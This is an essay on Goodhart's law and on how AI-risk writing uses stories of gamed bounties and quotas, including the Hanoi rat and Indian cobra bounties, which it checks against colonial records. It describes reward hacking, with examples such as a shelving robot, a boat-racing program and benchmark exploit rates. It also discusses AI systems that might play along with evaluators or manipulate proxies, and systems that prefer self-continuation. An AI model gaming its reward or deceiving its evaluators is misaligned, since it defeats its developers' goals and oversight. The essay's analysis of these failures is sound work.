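# Goodhart's law and stories of gamed institutions in AI risk arguments

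## What Goodhart's law says and how it entered writing about AI

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England and later moved to the London School of Economics. His original version was narrower. People cite the law to explain why exam grades, hospital waiting times and budget figures mislead. It has also become a standard reference in writing on AI risk, which covers how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm. Writers on AI risk usually pair it with stories about people, such as bounty hunters who bred cobras, Soviet factories that made useless nails and companies that faked their results. They use these stories to show that a system trained to raise a score may raise it in ways that nobody wanted.

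### The remark of 1975

Goodhart made his remark at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists two papers by him in the conference volume. Later writers usually cite "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience".

Central banks cannot set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s several looked for a quantity that they could influence and that moved with inflation. They settled on the money supply, which economists count in several ways, from narrow totals to broad ones that include more kinds of bank deposit. Goodhart gives his account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of what reads as his encyclopedia entry. Each country, he recalls, tended to choose the total that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships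 had broken down. Goodhart repeats a line attributed to the governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Some decline was unsurprising after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the totals that the central banks had chosen.

He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". One reason is that banks react to such pressure. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that falls outside the official definition, and the official total no longer matches what people have available to spend.

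Sources differ on when Britain adopted monetary targets. Goodhart counts the United Kingdom among the countries that did so in the early 1970s, but *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2020) starts the period a year after the Sydney conference. It is therefore safer to read Goodhart's sentence as a comment on relationships that had failed in several countries than as a verdict on British targets. He calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for it than for hundreds of more serious articles.

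Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the original sense with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales predict weddings a couple of months later and births a year or so after that. A government that wants fewer births therefore restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without them, or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting births. Nobody has cheated, and the couples have no interest in the sales figure. The prediction fails because the government restricted something that did not cause births.

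### How a regularity became a measure

The wording that most people know came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996) opened *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on the history of accountability, with the law in the form "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded Hoskin's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

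McIntyre credits Strathern with restating the law "more succinctly and more generally". Strathern's version is certainly more general, but I hesitate to call it the same claim.

Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities and an authority that tries to change one by acting on the other. Strathern's is about a single number used to judge people, and it suggests that those people will try to influence the number. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, point out that Goodhart's original formulation does not contain the word "gaming", which came into wide use in public administration only in the early 2000s. They compare gaming with tax avoidance, which exploits loopholes, and distinguish it from outright fabrication, which is closer to tax evasion. By that distinction, a factory is gaming its quota if it fills it with useless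 nails, but committing fraud if it reports nails it never made.

Strathern's version also omits Goodhart's hedge that regularities "tend to" collapse, and states that the measure ceases to be good, though Steele suspects that Goodhart himself overstated the point for effect. Both versions describe a loss of information. For example, a school may teach better under an exam target even as its grades become a poorer guide to what pupils know. Arguments about AI risk usually depend on the stronger claim that pursuing the measure damages the goal.

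### Campbell, Lucas and Kerr

That stronger claim is closer to Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, acknowledge that Campbell arguably formulated the idea before Goodhart.

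The American economist Robert Lucas published what is now called the Lucas critique in 1976. He argued that people adjust their behaviour to the policy in force, so a relationship estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another. Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the critique because Lucas offered a solution, which was to build people's likely reactions into the model. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the critique and adds that officials who have set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

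In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which complained that organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. For example, a university hopes for good teaching but promotes people for their research. This can happen without any statistical relationship breaking down, because the reward may have encouraged the wrong behaviour from the start.

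### Proxies, rewards and reward hacking

Machine learning relies on a numerical measure of performance. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a textbook definition in which a program learns if its measured performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the network means searching for parameters that give a low value of a cost function, which turns the network's errors into a single number. An algorithm adjusts the parameters in a direction that should lower this number, recomputes it, and repeats the process many times.

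Discussions of Goodhart's law and AI are mostly about reinforcement learning, where the number is a reward that the algorithm is designed to raise. The system acts, something scores the result, and the algorithm changes the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a second model that developers have trained on people's ratings of answers. A coding system may get its reward when a program passes a set of tests.

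Developers want helpful answers and working software, but nobody knows how to write "helpful" as a formula. So developers reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure or state, such as high ratings or passed tests. A proxy can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Thomas and Uminsky describe research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on which items in a medical record best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The data recorded billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and patients acquire those codes only if they can get to a doctor, choose to go and receive the right tests. The model had therefore largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

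Reward hacking goes a step further, because the AI system obtains high reward without doing the intended task. In an invented example, a developer trains a robot to put a library's returned books back on the right shelves. Inspecting the shelves would be slow, so the developer awards one point whenever the robot scans a barcode at a shelf. If 200 books come back in a day, a robot that shelves them all earns 200 points. During training, the robot happens to scan one book twice and collects two points, so the training algorithm makes that behaviour slightly more likely. Many trials later, the robot stands at one shelf and scans the same novel every five seconds. It earns 5,760 points in an eight-hour day and leaves the returned books on their trolley.

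The robot can do this without malice or any idea of what a library is for, because training reinforced whatever behavior scored well. This is gaming rather than fraud, since every scan really took place. Real examples can be just as simple. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo in which the computer player learned to pass forever if it was allowed to.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The library robot fails at this, but anyone can see the failure and the developer can easily fix it. Writers on AI risk worry about systems capable enough that the failure would be neither obvious nor easy to fix.

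### The route into writing about AI

An early step was a post of 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where many participants also discussed the future of AI. The post introduced Goodhart's law to the forum's readers, and its leading example was the Soviet nail factory. Given a target for the number of nails, the factories made many tiny useless ones; given a target for weight, they made a few giant ones. (The story may go back to a magazine cartoon.)

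The author then speculated about how such things come about. Superiors want a goal, G, that they have not defined. They write down a substitute, G\*, which has so far correlated with G, and give it to their subordinates. A few subordinates recognize what the superiors want and suggest a better substitute, but most pursue G\* by every available means. People who aim at G\* alone gain an advantage over those who try to pursue both. As a result, P(G|G\*), the probability of achieving the real goal given success at the substitute, falls over time until the correlation disappears.

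All this is about offices and governments, and AI came in only among the remedies, which included balanced scorecards, human discretion and small anarchist workgroups. The author favoured coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI a complete account of what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. If G were fully defined, nobody would need a G\*. But the scheme also applies easily to machine learning. Developers take the place of the superiors, the reward is G\*, and the step about competitive advantage resembles training that favours parameters that score well over parameters that serve the goal.

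*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, explicitly connected Goodhart's law to AI. Reward hacking was one of its five problems, and it listed Goodhart's law as one of several ways reward hacking could arise. A designer picks an objective that seems to correlate highly with the task, but the correlation fails once a system optimises the objective strongly. For example, a cleaning robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper credited the law to the economics literature and quoted it in almost exactly Strathern's words.

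In 2017 Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart failures into four kinds, a taxonomy he and David Manheim developed in their 2018 paper. In that paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The definition no longer involves central banks or the public whose reactions spoiled the forecasts. It covers any process that searches for high scores, whether a government, a firm or an algorithm runs the search. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider it especially critical for AI. Later writers call this power optimisation pressure.

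The change of wording affects the argument. Thomas and Uminsky reason that Goodhart's law applies directly to deep learning because deep learning, by definition, makes a measure the target. This follows easily from Strathern's wording but not from Goodhart's, which presupposes a regularity that somebody has already observed. The library developer had no data on how barcode scans relate to tidy shelves, so there was no regularity to collapse, and Kerr describes the mistake better. A chatbot's reward model is closer to Goodhart's 1975 case. It relies on a relationship between ratings and quality that may hold well enough for the answers people have rated, and training then puts pressure on that relationship.

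Manheim and Garrabrant write that people have stretched the law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means", and they acknowledge that their own categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. His evidence concerned monetary relationships in the early 1970s, so a claim about every optimiser needs other evidence.

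## The argument from gamed institutions to dangerous AI, premise by premise

Stories about gamed institutions often stand in for that other evidence. A writer describes an official who set a target and people who met it in some absurd way, and then turns to AI. *Goodhart's law*, a reference page by Ruben Bloom, Vladimir Nesov and others on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, does this in two short paragraphs. The first tells "the Soviet story" of a factory that was graded on how many shoes it made and began producing tiny ones: "Useless, but the numbers look good." The second warns against letting a powerful AI optimise a proxy for what people care about, on the grounds that by Goodhart's law the proxy will break down.

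The shoe factory example might be meant as evidence for the warning or only as an illustration of it. Readers can't tell which from the page, and several longer texts are ambiguous in the same way.

### How writers tell the stories

Two texts describe a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi, and one presents the rat catchers' motive with more confidence than the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that French officials offered a reward for each rat tail in 1902, and that people soon saw rats without tails running around the city. Residents had cut off the tails and left the animals alive, "perhaps to increase the future supply of now-valuable rat tails". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, states as fact that the rat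 catchers released the animals so that they could breed and supply more tails, citing Vann (2003). It says with equal certainty that a bounty on dead cobras in British India led to cobra farms, citing Siebert (2001).

Other writers tell the cobra story without a source. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) calls it an "anecdote" about Delhi and adds that when the governor cancelled the bounty, breeders released their worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The same passage tells of a dog in Paris that earned a steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine and then began pushing children in. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, attributes the cobra bounty to "a government in India" and a few lines later calls its examples "parables".

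Writers treat the Soviet nail factory story with the most caution. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, puts it in a footnote to its page *What is Goodhart's law?* and calls it "possibly fictional". The main text uses clickbait headlines, schools whose funding depends on test scores, and an unsourced claim that IBM used to pay programmers by the line of code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper proposing a form of AI that has no goals of its own, calls the nail factory "more colorful (albeit apocryphal)" than its other example, teaching to the test.

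Some writers use openly fictional stories. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a general claim about optimisation before comparing it to the old tales of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. For Russell, the moral is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* collects similar tales, including that of Tithonus, to whom the gods granted immortality without youth, and notes that "there are no actual genies".

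Eight of these texts compare as follows.

| Text | Story | Job the story does | Source given | Doubt admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum, *Goodhart’s law* | Soviet factory makes tiny shoes | Illustration, though the page gives no other case | None | No |
| AISafety.info, *What is Goodhart’s law?* | Soviet nails; IBM's pay per line of code | Illustration, with a hint of a base rate | None | Yes for the nails, no for IBM |
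| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hanoi rats; Volkswagen's emissions software | Rats: existence proof, with a hint of a base rate. Volkswagen: model of a mechanism | A reference for the rats, none for Volkswagen | No |
| *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* | Hanoi rats; Indian cobra farms | Existence proof | Vann for the rats, Siebert for the cobras | No |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Delhi cobras; the dog in the Seine | Model of a mechanism | None | Only in the word "anecdote" |
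| *Reinforcement Learning* | Indian cobras | Illustration, with a hint of a base rate | None | Only in the word "parables" |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | King Midas; firms that exploit legal loopholes; Soviet nails | Midas and nails: illustration. Firms: model of a mechanism | None | Yes for the nails |
| Russell | Genie, sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas | Illustration | None needed | Openly fictional |

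### What each job requires of a story

An illustration shows a reader what a concept means, and the writer may invent it. The story of Midas, for example, doesn't have to be true. An illustration works if the reader can see which part of the story stands for the proxy and which for the goal, but not if it depicts a different concept, such as fraud instead of gaming.

An existence proof is a single true case, which shows that something can happen but not how often. One documented case of people gaming a bounty is enough to show that people can game bounties, and a second adds very little. But the case must be true in the respect that matters. If residents of Hanoi cut off rats' tails to collect a bounty and let the rats go, they gamed the bounty. The further claim that the city ended up with more rats is needed only to show that a target can make a problem worse. The case must also belong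 to the right class. One neural network gaming a reward proves that neural networks can do so, which the story of the rat catchers cannot prove.

A base rate is how often something happens among all the cases in which it could have happened. Calculating it requires both the number of times it happened and the total number of cases, and stories provide at most the first. Fifty gamed bounty schemes would be a rate of 83 per cent if governments had run 60 such schemes, but 1 per cent if they had run 5,000. Few writers on AI risk state a rate, but several use phrases that imply one. AISafety.info introduces its examples with "This happens all over the place". Hendrycks and colleagues write that gaming "is not an unusual phenomenon" and support this with two human examples, the rats and school tests. *Reinforcement Learning* calls its parables "typical of many problems".

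Stories are hardest to use well as models of a mechanism. The writer needs accurate facts about how the episode worked, in whatever detail the mechanism depends on, and must then find the same working parts in an AI system. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* draws two lessons from the Delhi cobras: agents may collect a reward without producing the desired outcome, and designers may have to choose between continuing a failed scheme and making things worse by cancelling it. The paper also describes a boat-racing program that circled through the same three targets for points and never finished the course. The program supports the lesson about rewards well, but nothing in the race corresponds to releasing the cobras, so the lesson about cancellation rests entirely on an anecdote without a source.

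The purpose a story serves can change within a paragraph. A reader who sees the shoe factory used as an explanation may later remember it as a documented case, and a reader who has seen a dozen such cases may form an impression of how often targets fail.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that these stories serve has five premises.

1. The episodes happened.
2. They are typical of what happens when someone sets a target.
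3. Training an AI system fails by the same mechanism.
4. Stronger optimisation makes the failure worse.
5. AI systems do this in practice.

The conclusion is that a powerful AI trained on a proxy is dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues use all five premises. They present the Hanoi rats and the school tests as examples, suggest that such episodes are typical, and use Goodhart's law to explain what they have in common. They assert that a more intelligent AI will be better at gaming its goals. Their examples from AI practice are the boat race and two other cases: social media algorithms that promote enraging material to keep people watching, and hospital software that judged patients' needs by their past costs and so overlooked many sick Black patients. In the worst case, they write, a very powerful agent might optimise a flawed objective "without regard for human life". They explain in a footnote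 that, unlike most of their work, the paper is for a wide audience and uses "imagery, stories, and a simplified style". Disproving the Hanoi story would remove one example from the argument but leave its three AI cases.

The Alignment Forum's page is more vulnerable because the shoe factory is its only example. Without it, the page has only the law, the warning and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure, each with a sentence on how a proxy diverges from its goal. LessWrong's copy of *Goodhart's law* adds a more general reason for the divergence: a proxy describes only part of the real goal, and an optimiser pursues all of the proxy, including the parts nobody wanted.

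Russell's argument does not rely on any episode. He writes that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. In an invented example, a scheduling program divides 100 hours of cleaning among a building's corridors, offices and kitchen, but its score rises only with the hours spent on corridors and offices. The best plan then gives the kitchen no hours, because any hour spent there could have raised the score elsewhere. This happens only because the three areas compete for the same hours. If separate staff cleaned the kitchen, the program would have no reason to cut its hours, which may be why Russell writes "often" and not "always".

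Other texts also omit the institutions. *Measuring Goodhart’s law* starts from OpenAI's practice of optimising against a model of people's preferences, which the company tries not to do "too much". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines r\*(x, y) as the unobserved true value of output y for input x, and r̃(x, y) as the proxy reward used in training. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from r\*. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability towards outputs that score well on r̃ and badly on r\*.

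To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question either plainly and correctly (r\* = 0.8, r̃ = 0.6) or confidently and wrongly (r\* = 0.2, r̃ = 0.9). At first it gives the correct answer nine times in ten, so the average proxy reward is 0.63 and the average true value is 0.74. Training on the proxy reverses these proportions, which raises the average proxy reward to 0.87 and lowers the average true value to 0.26.

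Arguments of this type need only premises 3, 4 and 5, with premise 3 in a weaker form. They have to show only that training raises a proxy measure that can diverge from the goal, not that a chatbot resembles a rat catcher. They also don't depend on whether the cobra story is true.

Versions of premise 4 differ greatly in strength. Manheim and Garrabrant define the failure as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", but only the harmful outcome supports a conclusion about danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that optimising an approximate objective B at first improves the real objective A, but past a certain point A gets worse while B continues to improve. The paper compares this to overfitting, in which a model gets better on its training examples and worse on new ones. Machine-learning practitioners know overfitting well,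 so they have to accept much less to follow this comparison than to follow one with a Soviet factory.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* goes further and claims that optimising a measure "however weakly" raises the likelihood of missing the target. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. The two papers disagree about whether a little optimisation helps, and anecdotes like the snake story cannot settle the question. Mathematical results are more informative, but they hold only under certain conditions.

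There are now measurements for premise 5. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models that use software tools and reported exploit rates from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A program that drives a boat in circles has failed without endangering anyone. A writer must also show that the system has enough control over things that matter, and explain why people could not correct it. The stories help little with this, since the officials stay in charge in most of them. Even in the version of the Delhi story that ends badly, the governor could still cancel the bounty. Russell supplies the missing step separately, in a longer extract on AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, where he says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing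 and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar addition. That claim is not part of Goodhart's law, and it has its own supporters and critics.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Whether the human stories bear on AI depends on premise 3. A writer who defends it by pointing to rat catchers is arguing by analogy, and philosophers have worked out what such arguments need.

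The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes a heuristic role, in which an analogy suggests an idea worth investigating, from a justificatory role, in which it gives a reason to believe something. It adds that the two are not entirely separable. A developer who asks how a Hanoi rat catcher would exploit a new reward function is using the story as a heuristic. The question may uncover a real flaw even if the story is false.

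Justifying a conclusion about AI by analogy with gamed institutions takes more premises than the similarities between them. The 2013 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. Such conclusions are never certain, and the number of similarities is a poor guide to how strongly they are supported. For example, rat catchers and chatbots both receive rewards, and rat catchers presumably spent theirs on food, but this gives no reason to think that chatbots buy food. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* makes the general point that two objects sharing many properties does not by itself support the idea that they share some specific other one.

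The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse, building on an analysis by John Maynard Keynes, described the premises that an argument from analogy needs. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between the two systems, from vertical relations, which connect features within one system, usually as cause and effect. An analogy is strong if the shared features are the ones that caused the result in the familiar system, and if the systems do not differ in anything essential to that cause. The Canadian philosopher Paul Bartha developed this into his articulation model, which requires the arguer to state the vertical connection explicitly and then give a reason to think that it could also hold in the new system. A difference between the systems weakens the argument only if it interferes with that connection.

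The Hanoi story, taken as told, has a simple causal structure. Officials paid for rat tails, and a person could get a tail without killing the rat. Some of the many people looking for income discovered this, and the payments rewarded them for continuing. A training run can have the same structure. The invented library robot could earn points without shelving a book, it scanned one book twice by chance, and training reinforced the double scan. The rat catchers understood the scheme and an algorithm need not, but blind trial and error can find the same trick, so the analogy is fairly good for simple gaming.

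The argument gets weaker as the story involves more planning. Breeding cobras for next year's bounty takes foresight, and so did designing Volkswagen's engine software to lower emissions only during laboratory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues use the company as a model for an AI that might learn to "play along" with its evaluators. But the engineers' understanding of the test helped cause the cheating, so the comparison holds only for AI systems with something that functions like that understanding.

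*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes this distinction in discussing its experiments, which measured what happens as a system optimises harder against a model of human preferences. One failure it describes involves no strategy. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, so the preference model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper contrasts this with a system that actively manipulates the proxy. It says its models were probably not powerful enough to do so, and that its results might not hold for systems that were. Experiments with weak systems therefore leave deliberate manipulation untested, and this is where stories about scheming people are most suggestive but least secure as analogies.

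An AI developer can inspect a training run, change the reward and start again, whereas colonial officials in Hanoi could not rerun their rat bounty with better terms. But the comparison may also understate the danger from AI, because neighbours, laws and other sources of income limited how far a rat catcher would go to exploit the bounty, and an AI system may lack such limits.

No formula combines these considerations. Bartha (2020) agrees with John Norton, a fellow philosopher, that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema. Norton holds that facts about the particular subject justify an inference. If he is right, facts about training decide premise 3, and a writer who has established them has little further need for the Hanoi story.

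### The objection that analogies pass for arguments

The writer Matthew Barnett reached a similar view in 2024, after collecting analogies from discussions of AI risk. He objected that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments and often intend them as arguments. In his view, the analogies establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet they leave an audience feeling that somebody has a specific and credible model.

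Barnett also objected that such analogies are chosen selectively. A popular one compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and may maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison should be to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is logically possible, but saw no reason to think it shows misalignment is likely, since a writer who wanted a reassuring picture could just as easily choose the dog.

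Barnett allowed analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a mental picture, provided that nobody treats these uses as arguments. He also allowed an analogy to serve as one example in a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate a base rate. For that use, he required the writer to search for all the relevant examples, without favouring those that evoke the preferred image.

One commenter accepted much of this and replied with a rule of thumb that people are free to make analogies, but that analogies are low-grade evidence, weaker than models and reference classes. The commenter saw no sharp boundary between an analogy and a reference class. On this view, a reference class is better the less people seriously dispute what belongs in it, and two people who keep proposing rival classes are trading analogies. The commenter thought it fair to answer one analogy with another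 if the discussion then moves on to how each case resembles AI and how it differs.

Another commenter doubted that Barnett had a better alternative to analogies. The AI systems in question do not exist yet, and Barnett called his own more optimistic picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends without giving an explicit model behind it. An open analogy at least lets critics see the reasoning. This reply partly answers the demand for models of systems that nobody has built, but it is weaker for reward hacking, where researchers can train a system, vary the reward and observe the outcome. Others defended analogies as a practical necessity because few people follow abstract arguments easily, and suggested presenting each analogy beside a plausible competing one.

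None of the ten analogies Barnett listed is a story about a gamed institution. They include aliens, octopuses, an actress, human evolution, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the Terminator films. The closest is a remark by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that corporations are made up of people but pursue ends that are not simply an average of what those people want. Her remark is about how organisations acquire goals, not about anyone gaming a target. The list also includes a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about the sorcerer's apprentice, but it is a warning about machines that people cannot switch off in time.

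Barnett's criticism therefore does not automatically apply to the cobra and nail stories. A writer who compares AI to an alien species claims a resemblance between two very different things, whereas one who cites the Hanoi bounty usually claims that the bounty and a training run are both instances of one general law. That makes the bounty a candidate for the reference class. Barnett was most willing to take this use seriously, but his condition for it also applies here. None of the eight texts describes a search for targets that worked, so his charge of selection applies most strongly to premise 2.

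Policy research lends wider support to Barnett's worry about mental pictures. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, from brains and weapons to electricity and demons, and describes how they influence what engineers build, which risks scholars study and how judges apply the law. It cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

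The review lists optimisation processes, markets and bureaucracies, but no bounties or quotas. It says an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a frame such as "AI is a tool", but it does not apply to the claim that officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails in 1902 and got live rats without tails. That claim is either true or false, and colonial records can help to settle it.

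## Bounties on cobras and rats: what the records show

The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book about mistakes in economic policy. The name comes from a story in which people in British India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, then released the snakes when the government stopped paying, leaving more cobras than before.

Most retellings set the story in Delhi, but other details vary. The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012) quotes a finance professor who, on a Freakonomics podcast, attributed the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever" and said the administration ended up with too many cobra skins. Lucas and Fuller (2018), in *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship*, write that the government paid for cobra tails. They call the story an "anecdote" and the "presumptive basis" of Siebert's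 term. Both The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) and Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, report little evidence for the story.

### The snake bounties of British India

British officials did pay for dead snakes in several provinces over several decades. Many of the documents appear in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, a report by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake rescue and conservation group. The report draws on newspapers and government papers from 1868 to 1894.

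In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a large province in southern India, began paying two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake. That March people brought in 74 snakes and collected 18 shillings and sixpence. In March 1873 they brought in 425,057, about a third of the year's total. Over the year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the reward to cobras and halved it to one anna.

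A London newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, reported the cut that September, drawing on a medical journal. It mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the reward, but gave a reason to doubt it: the province had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. It attributed the cut to the scheme's expense. The order supports this reading, because it ended rewards for every venomous snake except cobras, and officials who believed people were farming cobras would hardly have kept paying for them.

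The steep rise in the monthly count could simply mean that word of the reward had spread. The mortality figures are also weak evidence of cobra farming. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) shows that recorded snakebite deaths in the Madras Presidency doubled while the government was paying for dead snakes, from 1,033 in 1871–72 to 2,094 in 1872–73. But recorded deaths from other wild animals, which cobra farms would not explain, rose even faster, from 227 to 519. Better record-keeping would explain both increases.

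Edward Nicholson, a doctor who took the possibility of gaming seriously, ran a bounty trial in Bangalore in 1873. He offered eight annas per cobra, four times the original Madras rate. Villagers eagerly took up snake hunting and sent in bags of up to 20 live cobras. When Nicholson cut the rate to three annas, the supply fell considerably.

He concluded that no rate would work. A low reward would bring in too few cobras to reduce their numbers noticeably. With a high one, people would search distant places for cobras and keep them "alive until required for the market", so the government would spend without limit while Bangalore had nearly as many cobras as ever. He recommended leaving people to kill cobras or not as they pleased, and the Chief Commissioner of Mysore agreed.

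Nicholson was describing gaming, since a cobra brought from far away would earn the reward without making Bangalore any safer. But he was predicting what people would do if the reward were higher, not reporting what he had seen, and he expected them to import and store cobras rather than breed them.

The allegation of breeding became more exaggerated as it spread. In Bengal, a trial in 1874 was an "almost complete failure", according to a newspaper report from that December. The reward of two annas was about a day's pay for ordinary work, but killing cobras was dangerous and uncertain, and most divisions reported no cobras at all. Two years later an English provincial paper, the *Driffield Times*, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875. It repeated an insinuation, in openly racist language, that Indians had reared nine-tenths of them (about 74,000) in their back yards.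 The Friends of Snakes Society finds this absurd and suggests a simpler reason for the jump in numbers, that the 1874 trial took place outside the snake season.

In 1877 the government of Bombay reviewed returns for the previous year, which included 140,828 snakes destroyed in the district of Ratnagiri alone. Snakes were still killing far more people than other animals were, and officials considered raising the reward. They decided against it because paying more for snakes "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them". They wrote that there could be "little doubt" of this, but cited no case of breeding and no expert opinion.

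Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson, its honorary secretary, replied in June 1887 that this was "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and vipers were unlikely to do so without a specially built enclosure.

Phipson also suggested how the rumour had begun. People who worked in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward if the young were venomous. Some may also have briefly kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers to claim on their young. Phipson thought the government should encourage the egg collecting, which removed snakes that would otherwise have hatched in the wild. Many of those snakes would presumably have died young anyway, so the government probably got less for its money from a dead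 hatchling than from a dead adult.

Sir Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, rejected the allegation in 1891. He argued that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes" because they took so long to reach full size. The government in Calcutta circulated his note to the provinces.

Fayrer supported bounties, and their opponents were using the risk of breeding as an argument against them, so he had a strong motive to call breeding implausible. The Friends of Snakes Society is therefore wrong to consider him an especially good witness because he supported bounties. His economic argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the egg collectors Phipson described claimed bounties on hatchlings and did not have to wait for the snakes to grow. Phipson is the better witness because he had no obvious stake in the answer, although his point about cobras shows only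 what naturalists knew in 1887, and zoos have bred cobras since.

These documents come from Madras, Bangalore, Bombay and Bengal, and none comes from Delhi. Delhi was then part of the province of Punjab, where the reward was two annas per snake, according to a list Fayrer published in 1878. A bounty in Delhi is therefore quite possible, but nobody seems to have produced a record of cobra farms there.

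### Whether anyone bred cobras

The cobra story combines three claims: that officials feared breeding, that people bred cobras for the bounty, and that released snakes made matters worse.

The fear that people were breeding snakes for the bounty is well documented. The allegation was in print by 1873, Bombay officials used it in 1877 to argue against higher rewards, and Fayrer was still disputing it in 1891.

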